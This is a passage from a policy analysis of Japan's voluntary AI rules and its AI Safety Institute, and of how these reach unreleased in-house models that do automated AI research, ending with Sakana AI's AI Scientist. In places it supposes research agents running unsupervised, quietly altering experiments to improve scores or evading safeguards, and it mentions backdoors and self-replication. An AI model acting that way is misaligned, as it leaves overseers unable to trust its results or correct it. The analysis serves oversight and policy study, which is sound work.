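The code has no penalties and works by "comply or explain", meaning that a company either follows a principle or explains why it doesn't. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reports that the government also plans to publish a list of the companies that comply, with links to their disclosures. Amber V found many Japanese users pleased with the effort but doubtful that large foreign companies would go along with it.

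In January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on, because an earlier draft of the code was presented as following the spirit of the Act. The federation also found it unclear what a company would have to write to "explain" properly, and asked for collections of good examples of both complying and explaining. It added that listed companies already publish governance and securities reports, and should be able to put the information there instead of filling in a new form.

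If "this is a trade secret" counts as a full explanation, a company can follow the code perfectly and disclose almost nothing. The code comes close to allowing this by stating that "compulsory disclosure will not be sought" for trade secrets or security matters. Since the code doesn't compel anyone to do anything, this statement mostly shows companies which reason to give for not disclosing.

The code sets one useful precedent for internal research. Data collection and model training both happen before release, so the government has shown that it is willing to use a voluntary code to ask about work companies do privately. It could use another code to ask about unreleased models.

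This code does not do so, and because it is addressed to those who offer AI to the Japanese market, its scope would exclude a company that only uses its models in-house. A company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one for its researchers is a harder case. As a provider, it should answer for the model on sale, but it could reasonably argue that the code does not extend to the stronger one. Rights holders could do little to close this gap, since in the lawsuit example they start from something they found online.

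The code might still incidentally expose some internal use of models. Developers can train a product on text that another model has written, and the disclosures are supposed to cover the types of data and how the company obtained them. A candid company might therefore reveal that an unreleased model had helped to build its product, though a company could also write only "synthetic data".

The government planned to start accepting responses around autumn 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the code works. Companies that care what Japanese customers and publishers think of them will benefit from being on the code's list of names. A company with no product has less reason to be listed, unless it hopes to win support from investors or public bodies.

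### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Developers can also report on themselves through a voluntary framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The framework covers the Hiroshima Process code, the G7's code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Because the code is addressed to developers, a company could more naturally describe its in-house models in such a report than in a disclosure about training data.

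At the expert panel's meeting in November 2025, the Foreign Ministry said that 58 countries and regions had joined the Hiroshima Process's group of supporters and that it now wanted to bring in more companies as well. Ikegai thought publishing guidelines and encouraging people to read them was not enough. According to the minutes, he wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed its guidelines, and called for more specific guidance and progress reports for model providers and for AI with a large effect on people's lives. He suggested the Hiroshima guidelines for advanced developers as a reference.

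Others at the meeting preferred rewards. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo proposed steering investment towards companies with good AI governance, much as some investors already favour firms with good environmental records. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC wanted the government to give companies credit for "white" reports, about what they do voluntarily, which she distinguished from "black" reports, about accidents and scandals.

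Her distinction helps show what voluntary reports are likely to miss. Suppose a developer lets its models run experiments overnight with nobody watching, and nothing has gone wrong so far. The company could honestly file both kinds of report every year without mentioning the practice, because there is no accident to put in a black report and little reason to boast about the practice in a white one.

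Anthropic's Japanese arm argued in November 2026 that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers. It also proposed that reports under the Hiroshima Process should count towards any legal duty to report, according to 日本時事新聞. This would spare companies from reporting the same information twice and give more of them a reason to take part. But a company could satisfy the legal duty with a report that left out in-house models, unless the duty covered them.

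## What the AI Guidelines for Business ask of developers

The AI Guidelines for Business contain the Japanese government's most detailed advice to companies that build AI. METI and MIC, which publish the guidelines, call them "non-binding soft law". Officials' requests since 2025 have mostly concerned products that outsiders could use, but the guidelines start with the collection of training data, long before there is a product.

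### From version 1.0 to version 1.2

METI and MIC published version 1.0 of the guidelines on 19 April 2024. It merged three older documents, on AI research and development (2017), the use of AI (2019) and AI governance (2022), according to METI's press release *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). Version 1.01 followed in November 2024, four months before version 1.1 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). The current edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is dated 31 March 2026. The main text explains what companies should aim for, and an appendix explains how to achieve it.

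Version 1.2 added a definition of an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", with a footnote saying that some degree of autonomy is enough. A model that plans and runs experiments overnight easily fits this definition. According to the ministries' summary of the changes, the new appendix warns that agents may do things nobody intended and that their complex structure may make them harder to control. It also warns that agents give attackers more ways to break in and that people can use them to write malicious code.

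The ministries postponed detailed advice on a related subject, "agentic AI", which a footnote in the main text describes as a system that pursues a goal by using several agents. According to the summary, this edition says only that such systems may amplify risks. Fuller definitions and risks are to follow in later years. Automated AI research can easily take this form, with one agent proposing ideas and another writing the code.

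At METI's study group on the guidelines in February 2026, one member suggested advising companies to isolate the environment an agent runs in and to give agents as few permissions as possible. The member reasoned that agents keep working without a person involved, so companies need to limit the damage when one misbehaves. According to the minutes, the member also doubted whether such general security principles belonged in the guidelines. The ministries did add the advice on minimal permissions to the appendix.

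### Developers that are also users

The guidelines sort businesses into three roles:

- An AI developer is a business that develops AI systems, "including business operators who research AI". Developers collect and prepare data, and build and train models. Version 1.2 makes explicit that their role includes post-training, which means adjusting a model after its initial training, for example to bring its behaviour into line with human intentions.
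- An AI provider builds AI systems into applications, products or business processes and supplies them to others as a service.
- An AI business user uses AI systems or services in its business.

A company that only researches AI counts as a developer under the guidelines, even if it has never sold anything. University laboratories mostly fall outside the three roles because the guidelines are for businesses, though the ministries suggest academic staff may find them useful.

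One business can hold several roles, and a role can also belong to a single department. When a research team uses the company's own unreleased model to write code, the company is using an AI system in its business, so it fits the definition of a business user as well as a developer. The definition of a business user is broader than the study group's idea of an "AI user", who has to get the system from somebody else.

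The rest of the business user's description fits such a company less well. Business users are supposed to follow the provider's intentions and keep the provider informed, but this company has no outside provider. Another department might count as the provider if it built the model into the company's research tools, since a provider can build AI into business processes. The ministries' summary includes examples of companies with two roles, but in the closest ones the company supplies something to others. For instance, a company that provides an AI system written with the help of a code-generating AI is both a business user and a provider. This example at least confirms that using a model to write an AI system's code counts as using AI.

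The extra role matters because some of the most relevant advice is for business users. The guidelines advise them to check that a system is working as intended, and to understand how accurate and risky its output is before relying on it. The new appendix recommends that users of agents regularly review records of what the agents did, and that a person decide whenever an output could do serious harm. It also warns that code written by agents may be hard to maintain, and advises companies to build up their own know-how. This is especially relevant to a laboratory whose models write the code for most of its experiments, because researchers need to understand that code to check the results.

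The appendix's part for providers also contains useful advice, including limits on the tools an agent can connect to and ways for a person to step in. A laboratory that sees itself only as a developer might never apply this advice, though the ministries encourage every business to understand the parts written for neighbouring roles.

### Before release and after

The part for developers covers data preparation, system development, and the period after development. This last stage may include models that are never released, since a company can finish developing a model without releasing it.

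| Stage | What developers should do | Does it apply to a model that stays in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Collect data lawfully, control access to it, look for bias | Yes |
| Development | Set requirements for performance and for limiting risks, build in security, keep work records | Yes |
| Development | Write policies on how others can use the AI safely | Yes, if the company's own researchers count as the users |
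| After development | Follow new methods of attack | Yes |
| After development | Document data, algorithms and development processes | Yes, but the company need not publish the documents |
| After development | Tell those involved about safety, failures and updates | Only if somebody besides the development team uses it |
| After development | Explain the system's limits to AI providers | No, unless another department counts as a provider |

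In the first stage, developers should handle personal data and copyrighted works properly, and consider controls on who can access the data before and during training. They should also train on representative data and check for unfair bias. All of this can happen before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

During development, developers should set requirements for how well the system performs in expected and unexpected conditions, and for limiting risks, for instance through guardrails. One of the ministries' examples of such a risk is "loss of control of a linked robot", the only mention of loss of control in the part for developers. When developers build on an existing model, they should check its licence and authenticity, among other things.

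In their text for developers, the ministries ask for bias checks but do not plainly ask developers to test a model for dangerous abilities. They come closer in the principles for all three roles, which ask businesses to analyse risks and make sure that people can control the AI, with regular monitoring where the possible harm warrants it. The ministries also direct developers to Japan AISI's evaluation guide, which reached version 1.20 in July 2026.

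The guidelines advise developers to keep work records so that somebody can verify the system later. The common principles suggest logging how the AI was trained, how it ran and the grounds for its decisions, including inputs and outputs from development. When deciding how long to keep these logs, companies should consider whether they might need them to trace the cause of an accident or settle who is liable for damage. This would cover the logs of an in-house agent running experiments overnight. The AI Promotion Act requires no such records, so an official who wants to argue that a careful developer would have them would do better to cite the guidelines.

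The appendix also cautions that when a large language model explains a decision, it produces a plausible reason rather than describing how it reached the decision. A laboratory that supervised its research agents mainly by reading their own reports would therefore audit them poorly, even if it kept every report.

After development, developers should document their data, algorithms and working methods, as far as possible in a form that third parties can use to check them. According to a note, they do not have to disclose all these documents. A company could document an unreleased model thoroughly without showing the documents to anyone. They would still make a later inquiry much easier if the company agreed to one.

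The requests to inform others have much less effect when a model stays in-house. The guidelines ask developers to tell "relevant stakeholders" about a system's safety, intended scope of use, failures and updates. The ministries define these stakeholders as the parties directly or indirectly involved in using the AI, and do not mention regulators. If the only users are the developer's own researchers, an internal memo would be enough. The common principles on transparency also allow for trade secrets and do not necessarily call for disclosure of algorithms or source code.

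The ministries recommend a cycle in which a company analyses the risks, decides whether to go ahead, sets goals, designs a management system, runs it and evaluates the results. No outside event triggers this cycle. The company carries out every step itself and also judges how much effort each risk deserves. The ministries warn that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate, but this warning matters little for a model that only the research department uses.

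### The Hiroshima Process code

The part for developers ends with the text of the Hiroshima Process code, which the G7's leaders endorsed in October 2023. The ministries encourage developers of "advanced AI systems" to refer to the code. They define these as the most advanced systems, including cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI systems. The definition has no threshold for computation or ability, so a developer has to decide for itself whether its systems qualify.

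The first of the code's 11 items calls for testing, which the ministries' own text does not. Developers should have their systems tested both by their own staff and by independent outsiders, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Testing should take place in secure environments at several points in the system's life, particularly before deployment and sale. They should also document their measures and try to make the data, processes and decisions behind a system traceable.

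The same item lists risks that the tests should consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and interference with critical infrastructure. One entry covers the risks of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". This is the closest the guidelines come to automated AI research, because the entry would cover a model that trains its successor.

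But the code asks developers only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". It does not describe a test for the risk of models training other models, or a result that should stop the work. It also does not distinguish a model that trains a small classifier on a researcher's instructions from one that runs a whole research programme with little supervision. A developer could sincerely say that it had considered the risk and then continue the work.

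None of the 11 items explicitly mentions internal deployment, but the second could cover it. That item calls for developers to look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse "after deployment including placement on the market". If selling a system is only one kind of deployment, giving it to a few hundred of the company's own researchers could be another. On that reading, a developer should monitor an in-house research model as it monitors a product. However, the code does not define deployment, and a company could argue that a model in the laboratory is still under development. The testing item would still apply in that case, because it covers the whole of development.

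The fourth item, on sharing information and reporting incidents, is the most useful for a government that wants to know about unreleased models, because it covers the whole life of a system and does not depend on a release. Developers should share, as appropriate, evaluation reports and information about security risks and "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". Recipients can include other developers, researchers, civil society and public authorities. If an in-house model unexpectedly became able to break into computer systems, a developer following the code would have good reason to tell the authorities before it had a product. But the code sets no deadline and does not specify how serious an incident must be or which authority to tell. It also protects intellectual property, which gives a cautious company a reason to share less.

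Under this item, developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". AI actors in the guidelines are the people and organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so the phrase does not refer to AI systems that try to escape supervision. A company that caught its own model evading a safeguard could still report it as an unintended capability or a safety risk.

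The sixth item refers directly to unreleased models. It asks developers to secure their algorithms, servers, datasets and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and to keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access. It also asks them to guard against insider threats, for example by limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". These measures are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, but they also offer some protection against a misbehaving research agent if the developer restricts its agents' access as well as its staff's. The item does not cover what authorised staff may do with a model, so a developer with perfect security could still let its models run research unsupervised.

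The third item, public reporting, applies mostly to released models. Developers should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases", with details of safety evaluations, known limits and red-teaming results. A company needs no such report for a model it never releases, even if that model is stronger than the company's released model and wrote much of the released model's code. Under the fifth item, companies should publish their governance and risk management policies, and a company could choose to explain in them how it supervises internal research.

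The ministries also expect developers that follow the code to take part in the OECD's voluntary reporting framework. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports. Participants said that preparing a report had improved coordination between teams and clarified how resources were divided between areas of risk, benefits that a company with no customers could also gain.

The guidelines also reprint a shorter set of Hiroshima principles for all AI actors, including users. These principles cover the use of advanced systems as well as their design and development, so a laboratory that runs another company's model should consider them. But they apply only "when and as relevant and appropriate", and the laboratory itself decides when that is.

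### The guideline under Article 13

Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act instructs the state to prepare guidelines, in line with international norms, for the proper conduct of AI research, development and use. The government did so through the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, in the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The Cabinet Office gave the public a week to comment on the draft, from 5 to 11 December 2025. The Headquarters adopted the guideline and the draft of the first basic plan at a ten-minute meeting on 19 December.

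Articles 4 to 8 of the Act assign responsibilities to the state, local governments, research and development institutes, utilization business operators and citizens, and the guideline is for all of them. In March 2026, officials sent a circular asking the Japan Hospital Association to pass it on to its members, mainly to make sure that operators used AI properly. *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that the term for operators includes overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan.

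For research, the guideline mainly extends coverage to the university laboratories that the business guidelines largely leave out. It asks institutes and operators to take the same kinds of measures, so a company and a university running a joint project on automated research have the same text to follow. The guideline also asks for governance throughout a technology's life, starting with research and development, so a company cannot reasonably wait until launch to start.

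The measures are general. According to Clifford Chance's summary, institutes and operators should set up a system of AI governance and keep improving it, for instance by following ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They should be able to explain the sources of their training data and outputs, give users the information they need, plan for business continuity and consider intellectual property holders. They should also reduce the risk of unlawful misuse and deal with unintended behaviour and malfunctions. The measure on unintended behaviour would apply to a research agent that behaved strangely in the laboratory. But most of the examples, such as warnings to users, contact points for enquiries and watermarks on AI output, concern people outside the laboratory.

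Clifford Chance points out that the Article 13 guideline neither defines "appropriateness" nor sets mandatory standards. The business guidelines are much more specific about logs, documents and the security of model weights, so they are a better starting point for a developer who wants practical instructions. The Article 13 guideline has the stronger legal basis because the cabinet's top AI body issued it under the Act, which provides no comparable basis for the business guidelines.

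This could matter for operators' duty to cooperate under Article 7, which arguably extends to the guideline because Article 13, like Article 16, is one of the Act's "Basic Measures". But the guideline asks only for voluntary efforts suited to each party's circumstances. Even if Article 7 applies, an official would probably struggle to show that a company had failed to cooperate with a request to do what the company itself thought appropriate.

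The relation between the two documents was still unsettled in March 2026. According to minutes from IPA (2026), one member of METI's study group suggested that a future version 2.0 of the business guidelines might set out how the two correspond. The minutes also record a request for a clearer explanation for the companies that have to use them. By August, One Asia Lawyers Group was advising clients to read both, because together they fill the gaps in the Act and form a practical code of conduct. The firm also noted that the second basic plan, from July 2026, contains a promise of active and constant review of the system, including the Act.

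### A new list of risks

The appendix to the business guidelines spends ten pages describing the risks of AI, under more than 20 headings. A panel of nine experts has been revising those pages since August 2026, and its charter limits it to them. The panel works under the METI and MIC study groups and is separate from the Cabinet Office's working group on the Act.

The current list of risks includes attacks on training data, false answers, leaks of confidential information, excessive dependence on AI, disinformation and energy use, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The appendix states that the list is incomplete and that a risk is not in itself a reason to hold back from developing or using AI. MIC concedes in its papers that the measures added for agents in version 1.2 were basic and not well organised, because the ministries had attached them to older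 text about other kinds of AI.

The next version may improve on this. It has separate draft measures for developers, providers and users, including minimal permissions for agents and ways to stop an agent that behaves abnormally. A laboratory would then find advice on controlling its agents in the part for developers, without having to work out whether one of its departments was a provider.

If the ministries added a heading on automated research, they would have to consider what a developer should do about the risk, because a table in the appendix matches each risk with the relevant principles and measures for each role. The published papers do not show whether the ministries plan to add one. The panel met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, and each time the secretariat withheld its explanatory papers. The minutes record that members held a discussion, but not what anyone said.

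The charter requires publication unless it might harm someone's interests or the chair or a paper's author considers secrecy necessary. 日本時事新聞 argued that officials had turned the exception into the rule, and urged them to explain why and publish at least an outline of the list. That seems right, particularly for a document whose authority depends on companies accepting it. An early outline would also let researchers point out a missing risk before MIC puts the new version to its senior AI council in early March 2027, with publication expected later that month.

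### What happens if a dispute reaches court

Clifford Chance says one reason for companies to follow the voluntary Article 13 guideline is to avoid the "other necessary measures" that the government can take under the Act. The firm calls this a broadly defined enforcement power, which seems overstated given the mild steps the Act's drafters had in mind.

The other reason is more persuasive. Clifford Chance argue that if an AI incident led to a dispute, having taken the recommended measures would count in directors' favour when assessing whether they had fulfilled their fiduciary duties (their legal duties to the company). A director who had ignored the guideline would lack an easy way to show care, and the other side could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does, though ignoring it would not necessarily be a breach in itself. Clifford Chance cite no judgment to support this, so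 it is a prediction about how courts will rule.

In February 2026, the government opened a public consultation on a draft handbook about how civil liability rules apply to the use of AI, according to minutes from IPA. The handbook could make it easier to predict how courts will treat AI cases, though it cannot bind the courts.

The argument about directors applies to internal research better than most of the other reasons companies follow soft law, because directors' duties cover that research and do not depend on customers. If thieves copied an unreleased model's weights after the company had let too many people access them, or a research agent with excessive permissions destroyed valuable data, the company would suffer a loss and its shareholders could try to hold the directors responsible. The shareholders could cite the advice on securing weights and limiting permissions if the directors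 had disregarded it.

A lawsuit still requires a loss and somebody willing to sue. The shareholders of a young AI company may be its founders and the investors who encouraged the research, and they may prefer to settle the matter privately. The argument is even weaker for dangers that fall mainly on the public, because directors owe these duties to the company. An injured outsider could bring a separate claim, but would first have to trace the harm to a model the developer had never announced.

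Either side in a lawsuit could use the records that the guidelines recommend, whether to show that directors supervised their research agents well or that they ignored warnings. The ministries remind companies that they must comply if a court orders disclosure. A developer that feared such an order might keep fewer logs. That would break no rule in the guidelines or the Act, but its directors would have less evidence that they had been careful.

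## Japan's AI Safety Institute and its access to models

The business guidelines refer developers to Japan AISI for advice on testing. Japan AISI is also the most natural public body to examine models directly, including unreleased ones. It can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and in April 2026 the Cabinet Office judged that the institute could not yet evaluate models on its own.

### A small institute with many overseers

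Japan AISI began with an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023, a month after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It opened in February 2024, the third such institute, after those of Britain and the United States, according to a presentation by its director, Akiko Murakami (2026), *AISIの活動紹介*.

The institute's secretariat is within the IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency. According to the institute's overview (J-AISI, 2026), twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the Ministry of Defense, as do five technical bodies such as RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office handles government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under Murakami reviews projects. Murakami is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

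J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" in its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), and admits that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The participating bodies also have different rules for handling information. A developer thinking of showing the institute an unreleased model would want to know who could see the results.

The AI Promotion Act as passed does not mention Japan AISI, whose tasks come from government policy. 日本時事新聞 reported that the working group's November 2026 outline would write a larger role for the institute into law.

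In a draft plan of 7 April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at Japan AISI, including people who also held posts at the IPA or RIKEN. The British institute had more than 200, about 90 of them specialists. Japan AISI received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in the one for fiscal 2025, still less than half of the roughly ¥20 billion with which Britain started. In December 2025, a digital policy panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had asked for stable annual funding, because a supplementary budget doesn't guarantee money for the following year.

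On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people at J-AISI, like Britain's institute. The Cabinet Office plan is for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. In May 2026, Murakami still described the growth to 60 as planned. Experts are scarce, and J-AISI reports that limits on public employees' pay make hiring harder.

To help fill the gap, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, for one or two years each. Three would work on AI security and national security. One would survey how people use AI, including cases of improper development or use. If the government wanted to find out how developers use their unreleased models, that official might well begin the work.

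### Guides that developers apply themselves

The institute first published its guide to evaluation perspectives in September 2024. A revision in March 2025 added advice on models that handle images and other media, and the current version, from July 2026, added advice on agents. According to an introduction by J-AISI (2025), both this guide and the one on red teaming are for developers and providers of systems built on foundation models. A laboratory that builds models only for its own researchers can therefore use them too.

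Until July 2026, the evaluation guide had ten perspectives: harmful output, false information, fairness, high-risk or unintended uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The July revision kept these and added two specific to AI agents, according to a summary by J-AISI (2026). The guide says the managers responsible for developing or providing a system should lead the evaluation, and it suggests adding experts from elsewhere in the company or from outside. It also says the managers should repeat the evaluation at suitable points during development, provision and use. A developer can therefore start evaluating a system long before release, though nobody checks whether it has.

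The red teaming guide covers who should be on the team, when to test, how to plan and carry out attacks, and how to fix what they reveal. It recommends testing before a system goes into operation and again afterwards. The March 2025 revision added detailed procedures based on a trial with a prototype system. Testers take an attacker's point of view, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's list of Japanese AI guidance. That works well for a chatbot that strangers will try to trick. With an in-house research agent, the developer also needs to know what the agent does when nobody is attacking it, such as whether it quietly changes an experiment to get a better score.

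The July 2026 revision of the evaluation guide comes closer to addressing that problem. Morrison Foerster notes that it covers autonomous behaviour, the use of external tools, and ways for people to observe and control an agent. Under the guide, developers should therefore now evaluate autonomy and, at least indirectly, loss of control. The ability to do AI research is not one of the ten older perspectives, and the firm does not list it among the additions. A developer could evaluate its model against those ten without measuring whether the model can design a better successor.

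In September 2025, the institute released a free evaluation tool based on the two guides, along with its source code and test data. The tool runs automatic tests and includes questions for the developer, such as whether it tracks where its data came from and whether it has written a system card, a document describing a system's abilities and limits. A company can run the tool on its own computers, which suits an unreleased model because the company doesn't have to share confidential information. The institute sees the results only if the company reports them.

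About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to suggest improvements to the tool. The members listed by J-AISI (2026) include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, but not Sakana AI.

### What the institute has tested

The Cabinet Office wrote in its April plan that Japan AISI lacked the resources and organisation to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. It noted that NEC and other contractors had developed the tool that the institute published under its own name. The institute also shared with other countries a dataset made by the National Institute of Informatics. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a spending plan from January, likewise attributes the institute's limited abilities to a lack of staff and money.

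The Cabinet Office added that the institute had not assessed models for deliberate malfunctions or analysed them for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. These gaps would be serious if the government wanted to examine a model that writes its successor's code, because a hidden fault could carry over into the successor.

Japan AISI has produced more through joint work with other countries. It belongs to a ten-member network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published reports on two joint exercises in mid-2025. One tested models in several languages, and the other tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Both were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they are weak evidence about the safety of any particular developer's model. The agents in the second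 exercise acted with some autonomy, but the exercise did not cover risks from automated AI research.

The institute also leads a Japanese project to build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). By May 2026, the project's subgroup on agents had translated foreign benchmarks into Japanese and checked whether models answered differently in the two languages. Its members described this as a first step towards building their own tests. The benchmark categories in METI's plan range from bias and leaks to robotics, and include one for agents but none for AI research.

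Under the Cabinet Office roadmap, which runs to fiscal 2028, the institute is to build a test environment and then use it. The ¥8.8 billion includes funding for a study of how to evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones) in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility. The subjects named for evaluation are chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The roadmap shows artificial general intelligence arriving towards the end of the period but lists no test for loss of control.

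### Agreements that do not promise a model

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to J-AISI's published summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models' abilities, limits and risks, and to keep discussing where the technology is heading. The summary does not mention access to any model.

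The memorandum with OpenAI, signed on 29 May 2026, is if anything looser. According to J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the memorandum aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. The two sides will exchange views on safety in particular industries and share knowledge of methods. J-AISI's summary doesn't mention access to models either. There is no public sign of a similar agreement with Google, Preferred Networks or Sakana AI.

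Both American companies had already promised more to the US government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes 2024 agreements under which the US institute was to receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. The full Japanese memoranda may contain terms that the summaries omit, but in its April plan the Cabinet Office treated testing new products from companies with such memoranda as future work. On the public record, Japan AISI has no agreed access to unreleased models, though it can study released ones much as any customer can.

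In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. That arrangement was also voluntary, so the difference between METR's position and Japan AISI's is how much access Anthropic chose to offer.

Other parts of the Japanese government and economy have received advanced models for a different purpose. OpenAI gave some financial institutions its GPT-5.5 model to help them prevent cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* (2026). The finance minister announced this the same day the institute signed its memorandum with OpenAI.

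A week later, Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government and some financial institutions could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security holes in software. In her May presentation, Murakami had said that Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public because of this ability. She called for hands-on testing of what such models can do, and noted that the British institute was already testing various models.

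It is unclear whether Japan AISI is among the government's users of Mythos. Even if it is, officials who use a model to find security flaws in a bank's software learn what the model can do for them, but not how many copies its developer runs overnight or what the developer lets those copies change.

### The case for an institute that has to be invited

On 22 October 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara asked the responsible minister, Furukawa, to strengthen Japan AISI further and to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws. He made the request at the first meeting of a new government council on AI and digital reform, according to the Prime Minister's Office. In his published remarks, he did not specify staff numbers, a budget or a power to demand models. He wanted to settle three other topics, all about spreading the use of AI, by the end of the year, and left the details of stronger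 AI governance until after New Year.

The best argument for the voluntary approach comes from Britain. The British institute cannot compel companies to share models either, yet it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before deployment, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Developers may be willing to show an unfinished model to technicians who cannot fine them. They could let the institute's staff test the model on the company's own machines, so the weights never leave. An agreement can also include a foreign developer that might be hard to reach with a Japanese order.

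A legal right to demand models would also have been of little practical use to an institute that could not evaluate them. It makes sense to hire people and build a test facility first, and the government can do most of that without a new law.

But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the British institute's access to models before deployment "has been under threat", because it depends on the goodwill of the developers. The British institute can also offer developers something in return, since it has the experts to find faults they have missed. Japan AISI, with a much smaller team, would have to persuade a company that one more round of tests is worth the trouble. Its knowledge of Japanese language and culture is a good reason to let it test a chatbot before a launch in Japan, but gives a company little reason to let it into a research department where the models mostly write code.

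A company can also choose what to show the institute. The most careful developers would probably be the most open, as with the government's voluntary survey of hiring software, so the institute might form too favourable an impression of the rest.

The government's plans for the institute also focus mostly on products. The Liberal Democratic Party panel wants developers worldwide to commission evaluations from the institute before they announce or supply a frontier model. The Cabinet Office wants it to provide technical information that helps keep high-risk AI products off the market. Such tests could protect the public from dangerous products, but like other measures tied to release, they would miss models that developers keep in-house.

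Two other parts of the Cabinet Office plan do not depend on a model release. One is technical support for investigations under Article 16 of the Act. The plan's examples are deepfakes, infringements of intellectual property and discrimination in areas like hiring, but the experts providing this support could also help officials ask a developer precise questions about its research agents. That possibility could also make companies more reluctant to share results with the institute.

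The other is collecting information on AI incidents, including foreign ones that existing reporting channels miss. The institute would exchange this information with its counterparts abroad and work with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on serious cases. It could then learn of an accident inside a laboratory even if no product was involved, but only if the developer had told someone who was free to pass it on.

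## Automated research at Sakana AI

Most of what outsiders know about automated AI research in Japan comes from papers and posts by one company, Sakana AI, and its university partners. The company has published working code, benchmark scores and some of its failures. Until recently, its research systems ran on language models built by other companies. In October 2026, Sakana AI announced that it would train its own model from scratch, which would give it an unreleased model entirely under its control.

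### The company and its ties to the state

David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in July 2023. Ha, the chief executive, previously led Google Brain's Tokyo research team. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Ito, the chairman, is a former Foreign Ministry official who sits on the government's expert panel on AI. Sakana AI's company profile lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on self-improving AI decades before it was practical, as chief scientific adviser.

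Investors put about ¥30 billion ($214 million) into the company's Series A funding round, Firstpost reported. About a year later, the Series B raised $135 million and valued the company at ¥400 billion (roughly $2.6 billion), according to eWeek's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn*. The shareholders include Google, NVIDIA, Japan's three largest banks and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies.

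Sakana AI does research and also has many customers. It offers a free chatbot, Sakana Chat, and released a phone app for it in December 2026. It sells Marlin, an agent that researches business questions and writes reports. It also sells access to Fugu, which directs other companies' models, and to Namazu, a family of open models it has adapted to Japanese.

The Japanese state is also a customer. Sakana AI has studied for the Defense Ministry and its procurement agency how AI could speed up observation, reporting and the analysis of intelligence from many sources. On 27 November 2026 it set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to make this work one of its core businesses (Sakana AI, 2026). Its senior advisers include a retired American admiral, Michael Rogers, and a former CIA station chief, Tom Moran. Sakana AI had earlier won an award in a competition that the American and Japanese defence authorities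 ran jointly, where it entered proposals on biodefence and disinformation.

METI and NEDO, a public agency that funds new technology, also backed research that went into Sakana AI's Namazu Small model. METI is one of the two ministries that publish the voluntary AI guidelines, so it helps pay for model development at a company those guidelines address.

Officials therefore have much more everyday contact with Sakana AI than with most foreign developers, but that contact concerns particular contracts. Defence work may even make the company harder to examine, because Sakana Defense is supposed to protect highly classified information, and a civilian body such as Japan AISI could find it difficult to access anything the two businesses share.

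### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a system that carries out a machine learning study from the first idea to the finished paper. In the first version, from 2024, a person had to write a template of working code for each new topic. The system then changed the code, ran experiments one after another, drew the graphs and wrote the paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Scientist-v2* that working in a strict sequence often led to short-sighted experiments, and they built a second version that needs no template.

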